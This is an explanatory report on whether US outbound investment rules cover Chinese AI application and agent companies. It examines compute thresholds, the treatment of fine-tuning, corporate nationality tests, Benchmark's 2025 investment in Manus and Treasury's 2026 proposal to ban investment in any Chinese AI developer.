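# Should US outbound investment rules reach Chinese AI application and agent companies?

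## What do the US outbound investment rules restrict, and how do they define AI?

The US Treasury's Outbound Investment Security Program bans some American investments in sensitive technology in China and requires investors to report others. It covers semiconductors, quantum technology and artificial intelligence. The United States has long screened incoming foreign investment and controlled exports of sensitive goods, but limits on where Americans may invest are much newer. Treasury has run this program only since January 2025.

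Treasury wrote the AI provisions largely with model developers in mind, which are companies that train their own large AI models, and the provisions fit other companies less well. An application company sells a product that runs on AI models, usually ones trained by someone else. Such a product is informally called a wrapper. An agent company is an application company whose product carries out multi-step tasks by itself. Whether Americans may fund Chinese companies of this kind came into dispute in 2025, when the US venture capital firm Benchmark led an investment in Manus, an agent company with Chinese founders.

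### Who must do what

On August 9, 2023, President Biden issued Executive Order 14105, which declared a national emergency over "countries of concern" that use American investment to advance military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities. The only country it named was China, including Hong Kong and Macau. Its rationale was that American investors bring managerial help, prestige, contacts, access to talent and an easier path to the next round of financing, as well as money. That is why the program focuses on venture capital stakes and does not cover most purchases of publicly traded shares.

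The detailed rules are in the U.S. Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024), called the 2025 rules here because they took effect on January 2, 2025. Congress gave the program a statutory basis in the COINS Act of December 2025. Treasury confirmed that month that the 2025 rules stay in effect until it issues new ones, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's memo *New Guidance Issued and Changes Underway for US Outbound Investment Regime*.

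The duties fall on US persons, which means any US citizen or lawful permanent resident, any entity organized under US law (including its foreign branches), and anyone in the United States. US persons are also responsible for foreign entities they control, such as a subsidiary in which they hold more than half the votes or a Cayman Islands fund they advise. They must report those entities' deals as they would their own, and take all reasonable steps to stop any deal they could not lawfully make themselves.

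The target of the investment must be a covered foreign person, which usually means a "person of a country of concern" that engages in one of the listed technology activities. That term includes the Chinese government, Chinese citizens and permanent residents who are not also US citizens or permanent residents, and companies that have their headquarters, principal place of business or incorporation in China. It also includes any company in which such persons together hold at least half of the equity, votes or board power, so a startup that moves its registration to Singapore may still meet the definition if its Chinese founders own half of it. A holding company elsewhere can also be a covered foreign person if it has a stake in a Chinese company that does the listed work and more than half of the holding company's revenue, net income, capital spending or operating expenses is attributable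 to that company.

Covered transactions include equity purchases, convertible notes, loans with equity-like rights, joint ventures, new facilities in China and some stakes in foreign funds. If the target's technology poses what Treasury calls a "particularly acute" threat, the deal is a prohibited transaction and US persons may not make it. If the risk is lower, the deal is a notifiable transaction, which the investor may make but must report within 30 days after closing.

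Treasury does not approve deals in advance. Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026) lists the absence of case-by-case review among the program's main features. People in the industry often call the program "reverse CFIUS", as Cleary Gottlieb's *Long-Awaited U.S. Outbound Investment Regime Published, Will Become Effective January 2, 2025* (2024) noted, but the name is misleading because CFIUS is an interagency committee that reviews foreign takeovers of American companies. The Treasury Secretary may exempt a deal in the national interest, but investors must determine for themselves whether a target is covered.

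Treasury holds investors to what they knew or could have learned through "a reasonable and diligent inquiry". Commenters on the draft asked for a public list of covered companies and a safe harbor, a fixed set of checks that would protect an investor who completed them. Treasury declined both and said it would weigh the totality of the circumstances. If an investor wrongly concludes that a prohibited deal is allowed, Treasury can order the investor to sell. The meaning of a few words in the AI definitions therefore matters a good deal, because investors and their lawyers apply them before Treasury does.

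### The tests for AI

The 2025 rules define an AI system as a machine-based system that takes in data, builds a model from it and uses that model to make predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people set. Treasury also included any software, hardware, application or tool that operates "in whole or in part" using such a system. Coding assistants and agents that book travel therefore qualify, regardless of who trained the underlying model.

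An AI system triggers the rules only if the Chinese company develops it and it meets at least one test of purpose or size. The rules define "develop" in language that suits manufactured products better than software. The term means to engage in "any stages prior to serial production", such as design, substantive modification, prototypes, pilot production, configuration design and integration design.

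| Test | Investor must notify Treasury | Investment banned |
|---|---|---|
| Military use, or government intelligence or mass surveillance | The system's design is for such a use, among others | The system's design is exclusively for such a use, or the company intends it for one |
| Cybersecurity applications, digital forensics, penetration testing, control of robots | The company intends the system for one of these | No ban on this ground alone |
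| Training compute | More than 10^23 operations | More than 10^25 operations |
| Training compute, using mainly biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations | More than 10^24 operations |

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Treasury proposed notification thresholds of 10^23, 10^24 or 10^25 operations and chose the lowest, according to a comparison of the draft and final texts on the website of the law firm WilmerHale. For the ban, it proposed 10^24, 10^25 or 10^26 and chose 10^25, while for models trained on biological data it chose 10^24 over 10^23. For general models between 10^23 and 10^25, a hundredfold range, Americans may invest but must notify Treasury.

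A deal that would otherwise only be notifiable is prohibited if the target appears on certain US blacklists, such as the Commerce Department's Entity List. The purpose tests apply regardless of a model's size or training time, so a Chinese startup that trains a small model to control warehouse robots is developing a notifiable system.

### Building on someone else's model

In 2024, several commenters, including technology companies, objected that the definition would cover firms that merely add AI to an existing product. Some asked Treasury to delete the words about applications and tools. Treasury kept them, but said it aimed to exclude companies whose AI systems serve only consumers or other civilian users and could not affect national security. It also added two notes to the regulation that largely determine which application companies are covered.

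Under the first of these notes, a company that uses a third-party model counts as developing an AI system only if it carries out development activities, such as design or substantive modification, "with respect to" that model. Writing an application around the model is not enough. The U.S. Treasury gave removing the model's security measures or safeguards as an example of a change that does count.

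The other note covers customizing, configuring or fine-tuning an existing model, where fine-tuning means training it further on a smaller set of data. A company that does this only for its own internal, non-commercial use does not trigger the rules by that alone. The exemption does not apply if the use is military, government intelligence or mass surveillance, or if it involves digital forensics, penetration testing or robot control. That list does not include ordinary cybersecurity, so a bank that fine-tunes a model to guard its own network keeps the exemption.

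On the ordinary reading, a company that strips the safeguards from an open model and sells the result is developing an AI system, while a company that sells software that sends customers' requests to an unmodified outside model is not, however sophisticated the software. The rules are less clear about a company that fine-tunes someone else's model for a product it sells. Treasury exempted fine-tuning only for internal use, which strongly implies that commercial fine-tuning can count as development. But Treasury did not say that it always counts, and the regulation sets no threshold, in data, compute or changed behavior, for when a modification becomes substantive.

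The regulation also doesn't mention the parts from which engineers build most agents: lengthy standing instructions to the model, memory, connections to browsers and other tools, and code that splits a task into steps. The better reading is that connecting a third-party model to tools doesn't count as developing an AI system, because the note requires work on the model itself and Treasury wrote that users of such models are implicated "only to the extent they develop" the system. A lawyer could still argue that connecting a model to tools is "integration design", which is part of the definition of "develop". The better reading is an inference from the wording, and an agent company's investors would be relying on it without a ruling to confirm it.

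A company that uses another firm's model can also fall under the rules because of models it trains itself. Many products combine a large outside model with small in-house ones that, for instance, sort requests or recognize images. The in-house models are AI systems that the company clearly develops. They will rarely come near the compute thresholds, but they can meet a purpose test.

### One product, two totals

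Suppose a Chinese company takes an open model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), fine-tunes it on 1 billion tokens (fragments of text) and sells the result as an office assistant. Suppose too that the fine-tuning counts as a substantive modification, so the company has developed an AI system. None of the listed purposes applies, so whether the rules cover the system depends on how much computing power was used to train it.

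A common estimate is that training takes six operations per parameter per token. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on 1 billion tokens then takes about 6 × 70 billion × 1 billion = 4.2 × 10^20 operations, or about 1/240 of the notice threshold. If only the company's own training counts, an American investor does not have to report the investment.

If the original training also counts, and the model's first developer used 15 trillion tokens, the total is about 6.3 × 10^24 operations. That is 63 times the notice threshold and somewhat below the 10^25 threshold for the ban. The investment would therefore be notifiable, although the Chinese company contributed roughly one part in 15,000 of the total. If the first developer had used more than about 24 trillion tokens, investing in the company for the same product would be illegal.

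Treasury's explanation suggests that the total for a fine-tuned model includes the computing power used to train its base model. A commenter worried that companies would undercount by assembling systems from smaller models, and Treasury answered that the thresholds refer to "aggregate or combined computing power". A developer that combines several pre-trained models adds up the computing power used to train each, and one that builds a model by transferring knowledge from another counts the training of both. Developers of systems "derived from" other systems are also to evaluate the aggregate, and a fine-tuned model is derived from its base in any ordinary sense.

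The exemption for internal fine-tuning also suggests that the compute used to train a borrowed model counts toward the total. Treasury applied the exemption to the compute ban as well as to the purpose tests. Hardly anyone fine-tunes with 10^25 operations, so an exemption from that ban would be nearly pointless if the borrowed model's training did not count. However, neither of Treasury's worked examples is a plain case of fine-tuning. An investor could argue that only the fine-tuning compute counts, but relying on that without asking Treasury first would be risky.

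Counting the original model's training compute creates a sharp difference between similar companies. An application company that uses a very large model without modifying it is not treated as developing an AI system, so the compute test does not cover it. If a rival substantively modifies the same model, all of that model's training compute counts toward the rival's total, even though the two products may look identical to a customer. The rival's investors also need a compute figure that only the model's original developer may know, and they will often have to estimate it from published parameter and token counts.

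### The first 21 months

The U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), the October 2026 proposal to replace the 2025 rules, reports about 100 notifications in roughly 21 months. Venture capital firms, asset managers, investment banks, individual investors and entrepreneurs filed them. The figure combines semiconductor and AI notifications. It leaves out deals that investors dropped, judged to be outside the rules or failed to report, so it is weak evidence of how much money the program has held back.

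The program's first penalty was a $200,000 fine for an unreported investment. U.S. Treasury's *Enforcement* page identifies the investor as Amidi, LLC, the parent of the organization that does business as Plug and Play Tech Center. In April 2025, Amidi's Chinese subsidiary fund invested about $92,478 in Noematrix, a private Shanghai AI and robotics company, and Amidi filed no notification. The penalty dates from July 2026, and Treasury announced it on October 7, according to Simpson Thacher's memo *Treasury Announces First Enforcement Penalty*. *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026), a Newsroom America article, reports that Treasury found the deal through its own routine monitoring.

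The fine was more than twice the investment. The legal maximum is the greater of twice the transaction's value and a fixed sum, which U.S. Treasury's *Notice on Penalty Inflation Adjustments for Civil Monetary Penalties* (2025) updated, so the fixed sum must have set the limit for a stake this small. Neither a small investment nor the use of a Chinese fund as an intermediary protects an American parent company from a penalty. Treasury's notice does not specify which AI test Noematrix met. It was probably the test for control of robotic systems, which would have applied regardless of the size of the company's models.

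## Did the rules cover Benchmark's investment in Manus?

In April 2025, the American venture firm Benchmark, an early investor in eBay, Twitter, Uber and Snap, led a $75 million funding round in Manus. It did not notify Treasury because its lawyers had concluded that the 2025 rules did not apply. They argued that Manus did not develop AI as the rules define it, and that it was not a Chinese company. The rules cover an investment only if the target is Chinese and does the listed work, so either argument would be enough if correct.

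### The company and the round

Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, founded Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology in 2022, with offices in Beijing and Wuhan. Its first product was Monica, a browser extension that summarizes videos and documents. In 2023 the group set up a Singapore company, Butterfly Effect Pte., wholly owned by Butterfly Effect Holding, a Cayman Islands company, according to corporate records described in The Wire China's *Manus, Meta and a Deal That Goes to the Heart of the* (2026). Since Manus launched, its privacy policy has attributed the agent to the Singapore company. But the engineers who built the early version worked for the Beijing company, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, an analysis by a Chinese disputes lawyer.

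Manus released its agent by invitation around March 6, 2025. A demonstration video showed the agent doing long research projects and building websites without help. Admirers called the release a second DeepSeek moment, referring to the Chinese lab whose R1 model had caused some American technology shares to fall sharply earlier that year.

Benchmark's round followed within weeks. It valued Manus at $500 million, including the new money, and Benchmark partner Chetan Puttagunta joined the board, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Meta Just Bought Manus, an AI Startup Everyone Has Been Talking About*. Manus never confirmed the valuation. Its Chinese backers included Tencent, ZhenFund and HSG, formerly Sequoia's Chinese arm, according to Smith (2025) in *Mark Zuckerberg’s Meta is dropping over $2 billion for an AI startup*.

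### Did Manus develop an AI system?

Lawyers from several large US firms told Benchmark that Manus was a wrapper, according to Semafor's *US Treasury examining Benchmark Capital’s ties to Chinese startup Manus AI* (2025). Manus's agent ran on Anthropic's Claude, Alibaba models and possibly others, and Manus fine-tuned only some of them. The lawyers argued that a company that trains no models of its own does not advance the AI field in China.

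The legal test is whether Manus substantively modified the models it used, not whether it advanced the field, though the second question is close to the program's purpose. The lawyers' argument is strong for Claude, because Anthropic's customers send requests to the model and receive answers, and there is no sign that Manus altered it. Much of what made Manus distinctive was the software around the models, which plans a task, operates a browser and checks the results. On the better reading of the rules, building that software does not count as development either. Manus's advertised uses, such as screening résumés, planning trips and analyzing stock portfolios, also do not match any of the purposes on Treasury's list.

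The fine-tuned models are harder to defend. Manus used them in a product for outside customers, so it could not rely on the exemption for internal, non-commercial fine-tuning. The lawyers treated the fine-tuning as minor, but the rules don't define how much modification is substantive, and Manus has not published how much it modified the models. If the modification was substantive, Manus was developing an AI system, and the computing power used to train the original model probably counted toward the total.

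The notice threshold of 10^23 operations is low enough that this would probably have met it. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, a model with 7 billion parameters passes it after training on about 2.4 trillion tokens, and many open models of early 2025 had trained on more. The threshold for a ban is a hundred times higher, and a fine-tuned open model was much less likely to reach it. So the realistic question was whether Benchmark had to notify Treasury within 30 days of closing, which it could have done while keeping its stake.

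Under a more aggressive reading of the rules, the investment might have been illegal. The U.S. Treasury adds up the training compute of all the pre-trained models that a developer combines into one system, and Manus's agent used several. If the agent counts as such a system, the total includes Claude's training compute, which may well have exceeded 10^25 operations. This reading is weak because it would cover most of the companies that Treasury's note on third-party models was meant to exclude.

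Critics of the wrapper argument could also cite Ji Yichao, Manus's co-founder and chief scientist, who wrote on X in April 2025 that the agent had shown "emergent capabilities", meaning abilities that appear without anyone having deliberately built them. Semafor took this as a hint that Manus might be advancing AI. That is plausible, because by 2025 much of the progress in AI came from inference, the stage at which a trained model does its work. An agent company can improve inference techniques, such as running a model many times and keeping the best answer, without training anything. But the post has little legal weight, because the compute test counts only the operations used in training and the rules contain no test of novelty or ability.

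Ji had also trained models himself. In 2024 he released a series of open models intended to reproduce o1, then OpenAI's most advanced reasoning model, and wrote that the experience was worth "the equivalent of dozens of H100 GPUs", referring to Nvidia's AI chips. Fifty H100s running for a month at typical efficiency perform about 5 × 10^22 operations, half the notice threshold, although the compute used to train any existing model he started from would add to that total. Ji described the work as limited by his own time and money, which suggests a personal project. The rules concern what the company itself is doing when an American invests, so his earlier models would matter only if Manus was continuing that work. An investor had good reason to ask whether it was.

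### Was Manus a Chinese company?

Benchmark's lawyers also concluded that Manus was not technically Chinese because its parent was incorporated in the Cayman Islands and its workforce was spread across the United States, Singapore, Japan and China. A person familiar with the matter told Semafor that Manus kept all its data on Western companies' cloud servers outside China.

The rules treat a company as Chinese if it is incorporated in China, but also if its headquarters or principal place of business is there. The U.S. Treasury defines the principal place of business as the primary location where management "directs, controls, or coordinates" the company's activities. Registering in the Cayman Islands doesn't change that location, and neither does having a handful of employees in Tokyo.

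In April 2025 that location was probably Beijing. The Singapore company's registered address was still a secretarial firm's, as is common for companies without their own office, and changed to a WeWork only in June. In May, Foreign Investment Watch's *Outbound enforcement has started; Treasury contacting U.S. investors* (2025) described Manus as headquartered in Beijing. The company's executives spent part of that spring on a roadshow through New York, San Francisco, Dubai, Singapore and London, so its lawyers could have argued that management was already directing the business from abroad. Two months later, though, Caixin's *Chinese AI Startups Look Overseas to Cash In on More Mature Markets* (2025) reported that the company had moved its headquarters to Singapore, which implies that the headquarters had previously been elsewhere.

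Manus could also meet the definition if Chinese persons together held at least half of it. The founders were all Chinese citizens as of January 2026, according to Singapore registry documents that The Wire China examined. Xiao's shares count as Chinese despite a long-term Singapore visa, because only US citizenship or permanent residence would change that. Tencent's shares also count, as do shares held by a fund whose general partner runs it from mainland China or Hong Kong, even if most of the fund's money comes from Americans.

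The full shareholder list is not public, but the reported figures allow a rough check. If the $75 million all went into new shares at a $500 million valuation, it bought 15 percent of the company and left earlier shareholders with 85 percent. Even if none of the new investors were Chinese, Chinese ownership would have fallen below half only if earlier non-Chinese shareholders held more than 35 percent of the company. That seems unlikely, though not impossible, for a company with Chinese founders and prominent Chinese backers.

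Some evidence suggests that the rules did not cover the investment. Benchmark was Manus's largest shareholder before the company's sale to Meta, according to Caixin's *Manus Cuts Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer* (2026). If Benchmark's stake was about 15 percent, no founder held more than that. But the test adds all Chinese holdings together, so many small ones can still make a majority. The Wire China notes that Anthropic kept supplying Claude to Manus after Anthropic stopped selling to majority-Chinese-owned companies, and treats this as a sign that American firms no longer saw Manus as Chinese. But Anthropic was applying its own policy, and by then Benchmark had already invested and Manus had moved.

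Even if the Cayman parent was not Chinese, the rules could cover it as a holding company if more than half of its revenue, income or spending ran through a Chinese company doing the listed work. The parent would not have to own that company, because contractual power over the company's management is enough. The Cayman parent did not own all of Beijing Butterfly Effect in early 2025, when Xiao personally held 28 percent. Chinese startups often use contracts to tie such a company to an offshore parent, but it is unclear whether Manus did.

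The group had at least one other Chinese unit, Beijing Red Butterfly Technology, which was wholly owned by a Hong Kong company in the Butterfly Effect group. In mid-May 2025, weeks after Benchmark's round, Taibo's *Manus affiliated company Beijing Red Butterfly Technology increases capital by 100%* (2025) reported that the unit had doubled its registered capital to $20 million and made Xiao its legal representative. Registered capital is what shareholders commit to contribute, and it may not have been spent yet. Still, the increase suggests that the company had not already left China. If most of the engineers were still working in Beijing and Wuhan, the group could easily have incurred more than half of its operating expenses in China.

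None of these tests depends on where the servers are. Server location could matter to an American customer worried that Beijing might obtain its files, but the outbound rules deal with who owns and runs a company and what it develops.

Judging by the public facts, the claim that Manus was not Chinese was probably wrong in April 2025. Benchmark's lawyers could presumably see the shareholder list and may have had better grounds for the claim than outsiders know of. If they did not, Benchmark's defense depended on the wrapper argument, and therefore on how heavily Manus had modified the models it fine-tuned.

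### Treasury's inquiry

Semafor reported on May 9, 2025 that Treasury had sent Benchmark an inquiry after people in the technology industry criticized the deal. Treasury essentially asked whether the new rules covered the investment and, if not, why not. Benchmark had not yet replied, and one person expected it to repeat its lawyers' reasoning. Benchmark and Treasury declined to comment.

Treasury was contacting other investors at about the same time. Lawyers and consultants told Foreign Investment Watch that officials were asking venture capital and private equity firms about particular deals, including whether and how they had considered the rules beforehand. Laura Black of White & Case said that officials also questioned investors who had filed notifications. She added that when several Americans join a notifiable round, each must file separately, so Benchmark's filing would not have excused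 any American co-investor in Manus. Phil Ludvigson of King & Spalding, a former Treasury official, had expected the inquiries because Treasury had signaled six months earlier that it would enforce the rules as written even if changes were coming. Stephen Heifetz of Wilson Sonsini saw enforcement as "all up-side" politically because both parties liked the program.

The law firm Proskauer identified the same two issues that Benchmark's lawyers had addressed. Proskauer's *Treasury's Latest Moves* called such questions difficult to answer for many transactions and said the case could set an important precedent. On the AI question, its summary distinguishes between companies that develop their own models, where the investment must be reported, and companies that build on existing models. It leaves out companies that modify a model someone else trained, which is the possibility that matters most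 for Manus.

Favorable legal advice would have given Benchmark only limited protection. The rules excuse an investor who makes a reasonable inquiry and still doesn't learn a relevant fact. Benchmark's lawyers apparently knew about the fine-tuning and the offices in China, and their conclusion depended on how they read the law. Their opinions would help show good faith, but Treasury had refused to create a safe harbor. Benchmark's board seat also gave it a continuing source of information. If an investor learns after closing of facts that would have brought the deal under the rules, it must notify Treasury within 30 days.

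Treasury has published no outcome. Six months after the inquiry, McDermott's *US Treasury's Outbound Investment Security Program* (2025) noted that Treasury had not publicized any enforcement action or settlement under the program. Treasury announced the program's first penalty, against Amidi, in October 2026. Officials may have accepted the wrapper argument or let the matter drop. Benchmark could also have filed late without the public knowing, because Treasury must generally keep notifications confidential. Benchmark has since left the company, and Tencent acquired Benchmark's former stake after Beijing forced Meta to undo its purchase of Manus. Benchmark's exit would not erase a duty to report the original investment, but Treasury no longer has a practical reason to order a sale.

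Benchmark invested in Manus before the company moved to Singapore, so the move could not have supported Benchmark's position at the time. The investment came in April 2025 and the inquiry by early May. Manus changed its address in Singapore in June, its headquarters move was reported in July, and by August the Financial Times had found its offices in China empty. Some later accounts confuse this order, such as TechCrunch's December 2025 report, which describes Manus as a Singapore-based startup that appeared that spring. The move may have been partly a response to the dispute, and Caixin reported in July that some people saw it as an attempt to soften the effect of US investment restrictions.

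### The reaction in Washington and Silicon Valley

Bloomberg News reported the investment in late April. Republican senators soon portrayed it as effectively helping the Chinese government and suggested that Congress should act, according to Bloomberg Law's *Benchmark's Manus Deal Sparks Backlash Over Chinese AI* (2025). John Cornyn of Texas, who also sponsored outbound investment legislation, asked on X in May who thought Americans should "subsidize our biggest adversary in AI" and, according to Fortune's Smith, answered "Not me." Cornyn was concerned that the Chinese Communist Party would use the technology against the United States economically and militarily. That objection doesn't depend on who trained the underlying models, so the wrapper argument does not refute it.

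At a Senate hearing on May 8, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, was asked whether the investment served the national interest. He didn't answer directly. He said America's greatest advantage in digital technology had been attracting the most talented people from abroad and connecting them with venture capital. He conceded that there was "a really good question" about whether investments in companies like Manus help the United States, and kept returning to the idea that talented people should come to America and raise money there. His answer supports funding Chinese founders who emigrate much more than it supports funding a team still in Beijing.

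Some of the harshest criticism came from other venture capitalists. Josh Wolfe, co-founder of Lux Capital, wrote that the investment "makes zero sense". Delian Asparouhov, a partner at Founders Fund, posted that he was not calling Benchmark's partners Chinese assets, but that they were "def assets to China". He later compared the deal to funding the Russian space program in 1972. The comparison assumes that Manus was part of a national effort, but The Wire China reported that Manus had turned down Chinese officials' requests for meetings and offers of investment. Semafor's reporter wrote that $75 million would not pay for much AI research, but that someone in government should still have examined the deal for national security risks.

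Benchmark said little in public. One of its general partners, Bill Gurley, had argued in April that new curbs on sales of Nvidia's H20 chips would "enhance & accelerate Chinese AI innovation", the opposite of what Washington intended. He did not mention Manus, and his argument doesn't apply as easily to investment. A company that cannot buy American chips has a reason to develop substitutes, while one that loses an American investor may find the money elsewhere.

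## How far have Congress and Treasury moved to cover agent companies?

From 2021 to 2025, members of Congress debated whether to restrict American investment in whole sectors of Chinese technology or to punish particular Chinese companies. They paid little attention to the difference between companies that train AI models and companies that build on them. The law they passed in December 2025 leaves that distinction to Treasury, which proposed in October 2026 to ban investment in Chinese developers of any AI system.

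### Sectors or named companies

Senator John Cornyn, the Texas Republican who later attacked Benchmark's investment in Manus, introduced his first bill on outbound investment in 2021 with Bob Casey, a Pennsylvania Democrat. It would have created a federal committee to review American investments that could move critical production or technology to rival countries. Congress left it out of the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. In July 2023 the Senate voted 91 to 6 for a Cornyn-Casey measure that would only have required investors to notify Treasury of deals in sectors such as semiconductors and AI, but the final defense bill that year omitted it.

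The main obstacle was Patrick McHenry, the North Carolina Republican who then chaired the House Financial Services Committee. He preferred sanctions on named companies, and Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican, sponsored a bill of that kind. With a list, investors know exactly which companies to avoid, and sanctions can cut off much more than investment. According to the Congressional Research Service, opponents of a separate investment program also argued that existing sanctions and export controls were sufficient.

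Michael McCaul, the Texas Republican who then chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Gregory Meeks, its senior Democrat, backed limits on whole sectors. Supporters of that approach usually argue that a company on a sanctions list can change its name or set up a new affiliate faster than officials can update the list. A list is also likely to miss startups. Manus released its agent only weeks before Benchmark invested, and officials would have had little reason to sanction it before then.

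In December 2024, negotiators combined the two approaches in a government funding bill, but Congress dropped the investment provisions after Donald Trump and Elon Musk attacked the larger package. Cornyn and Catherine Cortez Masto, a Nevada Democrat, tried again in March 2025 with the FIGHT China Act, which also paired sector limits with sanctions. *The COINS Act and the New Era of Outbound Investment Controls* (Sussman, 2026) describes the COINS Act as the version that Congress finally agreed on after such bills. Trump signed the act on December 18, 2025, as part of the annual defense bill.

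The compromise gave each side its preferred tool. Treasury runs the program of bans and notifications for whole sectors, and the president can sanction companies in China, including Hong Kong and Macau, that knowingly have "significant operations" in the defense or surveillance technology sectors, according to Latham & Watkins. Sanctions would rarely affect a company that sells an agent for planning trips or screening résumés, so the sector rules matter more for most agent companies.

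Cornyn's criticism of the Manus deal seems to be the closest any lawmaker came to addressing investment in application companies. He objected to helping a Chinese AI competitor and did not discuss how the law should distinguish a model from a product built on it. The FIGHT China Act predates Benchmark's investment, so it cannot have been a response to Manus.

### What the Act leaves to Treasury

The Act names five sectors: semiconductors and microelectronics, AI systems, quantum information technologies, high-performance computing and supercomputing, and hypersonic systems. It does not list AI applications or agents separately. Treasury may set the technical parameters that make a technology in each sector "prohibited" or "notifiable", according to *Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs* (2026), a Newsroom America summary of the department's announcement.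 Treasury may also add sectors after consulting congressional committees and taking public comments.

Treasury's power over the existing regulations is just as broad. The new regulations must "amend, terminate, supersede, revoke, or streamline" the 2025 rules as necessary. The law firm Covington (2025), which quotes this clause, reads it as giving Treasury flexibility to resolve conflicts between the statute and those rules. The clause would also allow Treasury to narrow or widen the program. Congress thus gave the program a permanent legal basis without deciding how much of the Chinese AI industry it should cover.

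The Act changes the definition of a covered foreign person more directly. It omits the 2025 rules' revenue and spending test for offshore holding companies and relies on direct or indirect ownership of 50 percent, according to Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026). That could narrow the program. Suppose non-Chinese funds own 60 percent of a Cayman Islands parent that spends most of its money on engineers at a Beijing subsidiary. The parent is covered under the spending test but would not be under the ownership test alone. Skadden found it unclear whether the change would matter much in practice.

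The Act also provides for non-binding feedback from Treasury, according to its text on ETO Agora, a database of AI laws. This could help investors in agent companies, who have had to guess how much fine-tuning counts as development under the 2025 rules. But investors who relied on a favorable answer would still bear some risk, because Treasury could later decide differently.

### Lawyers expected little change

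Most law firms saw the Act as a continuation of the 2025 rules. O'Melveny's *New Law Refines Scope of Outbound Investment Security Program* (2025) described it as a refinement. Sidley's *The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act of 2025* (2026) found the new framework similar to the old one, and Freshfields' *New Outbound Investment Legislation and FAQs* (2026) called investors' position "largely status quo". Skadden was also unconcerned by the longer list of countries, because existing sanctions already restrict investment in Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela.

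These were reasonable readings of the statute, but they could not show how Treasury would use its discretion. Clifford Chance's *The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act* (2025) did note that the Treasury Secretary could set the technical parameters by regulation. Those parameters had determined which AI deals were legal, which required a notice and which fell outside the program.

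### A ban without size or purpose tests

Treasury published its proposal on October 22, 2026, and it appeared in the Federal Register on October 26. It would replace the 2025 rules with a new Part 851 of the federal regulations. The AI provisions refer to "super intelligence systems", or SI systems. *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals* (Stan, 2026) attributes this wording to an executive order that President Trump issued on September 29, which renamed AI as super intelligence. The proposal's term can cover ordinary AI products, whereas AI researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than people.

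The proposal would remove the tests of purpose and training compute. WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026) explains that Americans could not invest in a covered foreign person that develops any SI system. They also could no longer make a smaller AI deal and report it.

The roughly 100 notifications Treasury has received include some for AI deals that were legal. The proposed rule would prohibit most deals of this kind. It would probably also prohibit an investment like Amidi's in Noematrix, which Amidi was fined only for failing to report.

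Treasury dropped the thresholds because AI is advancing too quickly for a single benchmark to identify advanced models, according to Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026). That is a good argument against a fixed compute threshold. As training methods improve, developers need less computing power to reach a given level of ability, so the models that fall below a limit set in 2024 become more capable each year. But Treasury could have addressed the problem by lowering the threshold for a ban and requiring notice of everything below it. The argument also has little to do with companies that train no models.

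Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said more generally that the aim was to stop adversaries "from using U.S. investment to develop critical technologies". Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, said that capital can speed up military capabilities "just as surely as technology transfer can" (Wiseman and Tang, 2026, *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*). Both statements support restricting investment in sensitive technology, but neither explains why an office assistant or a photo editor belongs in that category. In 2024, Treasury had aimed to exclude civilian AI that posed no security risk.

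### Does building an agent count?

Rhodium Group reads the proposed definition of an SI system as covering anything that runs on a model, including agent software, industrial and humanoid robots, autonomous vehicles and drones. On that reading, Manus's agent is an SI system even though Anthropic and Alibaba trained the models it runs on.

The breadth of that definition is not entirely new, because the 2025 rules already count software that uses an AI system as an AI system. Application companies fall outside those rules mainly because of Treasury's note on third-party models and the tests of purpose and compute.

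Without those tests, much more depends on what it means to "develop" a system. Treasury says the proposal carries over "certain definitions and concepts" from the 2025 rules where they are consistent with the statute. If the final rule keeps the substance of the note, a company that only writes software around an unmodified model would stay outside the ban. If it doesn't, a company that writes an agent would be its developer in the ordinary sense of the word, and Americans could not invest in it. Rhodium Group's list of products covers what counts as an SI system but does not settle who counts as the developer.

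The table compares four kinds of Chinese company. It assumes that none of them has a military, surveillance or other listed purpose.

| What the company does | 2025 rules | Proposed 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Trains a general model with 10^24 operations | Investor must notify Treasury | Banned |
| Trains a small model for a photo app with 10^21 operations | Not covered | Banned |
| Fine-tunes a small outside model and sells the product, with total training compute below 10^23 operations | Not covered | Banned if the fine-tuning counts as development |
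| Builds only the agent software, on an unmodified model | Not covered, on the better reading | Banned if writing the software counts as development |

Even if Treasury keeps the note, the proposed rule would reach many agent companies. The small models that an agent company trains for itself, perhaps to recognize buttons on a web page, seldom affect whether the 2025 rules cover it, but under the proposed rule one such model could make the whole company off-limits to American investors. A company could avoid the ban by using only unmodified outside models, but it would give up a common way to make its product cheaper and more reliable.

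How the rules treat internal fine-tuning would matter for the same reason. Without an exemption like the one in the 2025 rules, a Chinese retailer that adapted an open model to forecast its own inventory might count as a developer of an SI system, which would bar American funds from buying a private stake in it.

### Manus under the proposed rule

If Manus's fine-tuning counted as development, Benchmark probably only had to file a notice under the rules in force when it invested in April 2025. Under the proposed rule, the same fine-tuning would have made the investment illegal, regardless of how much computing power anyone had used.

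If Manus had built only the agent software and modified no models, the outcome would depend on the meaning of "develop". Benchmark's lawyers could repeat their wrapper argument if the note on third-party models still applied. Without the note, the argument would fail, because Manus designed and built its own agent.

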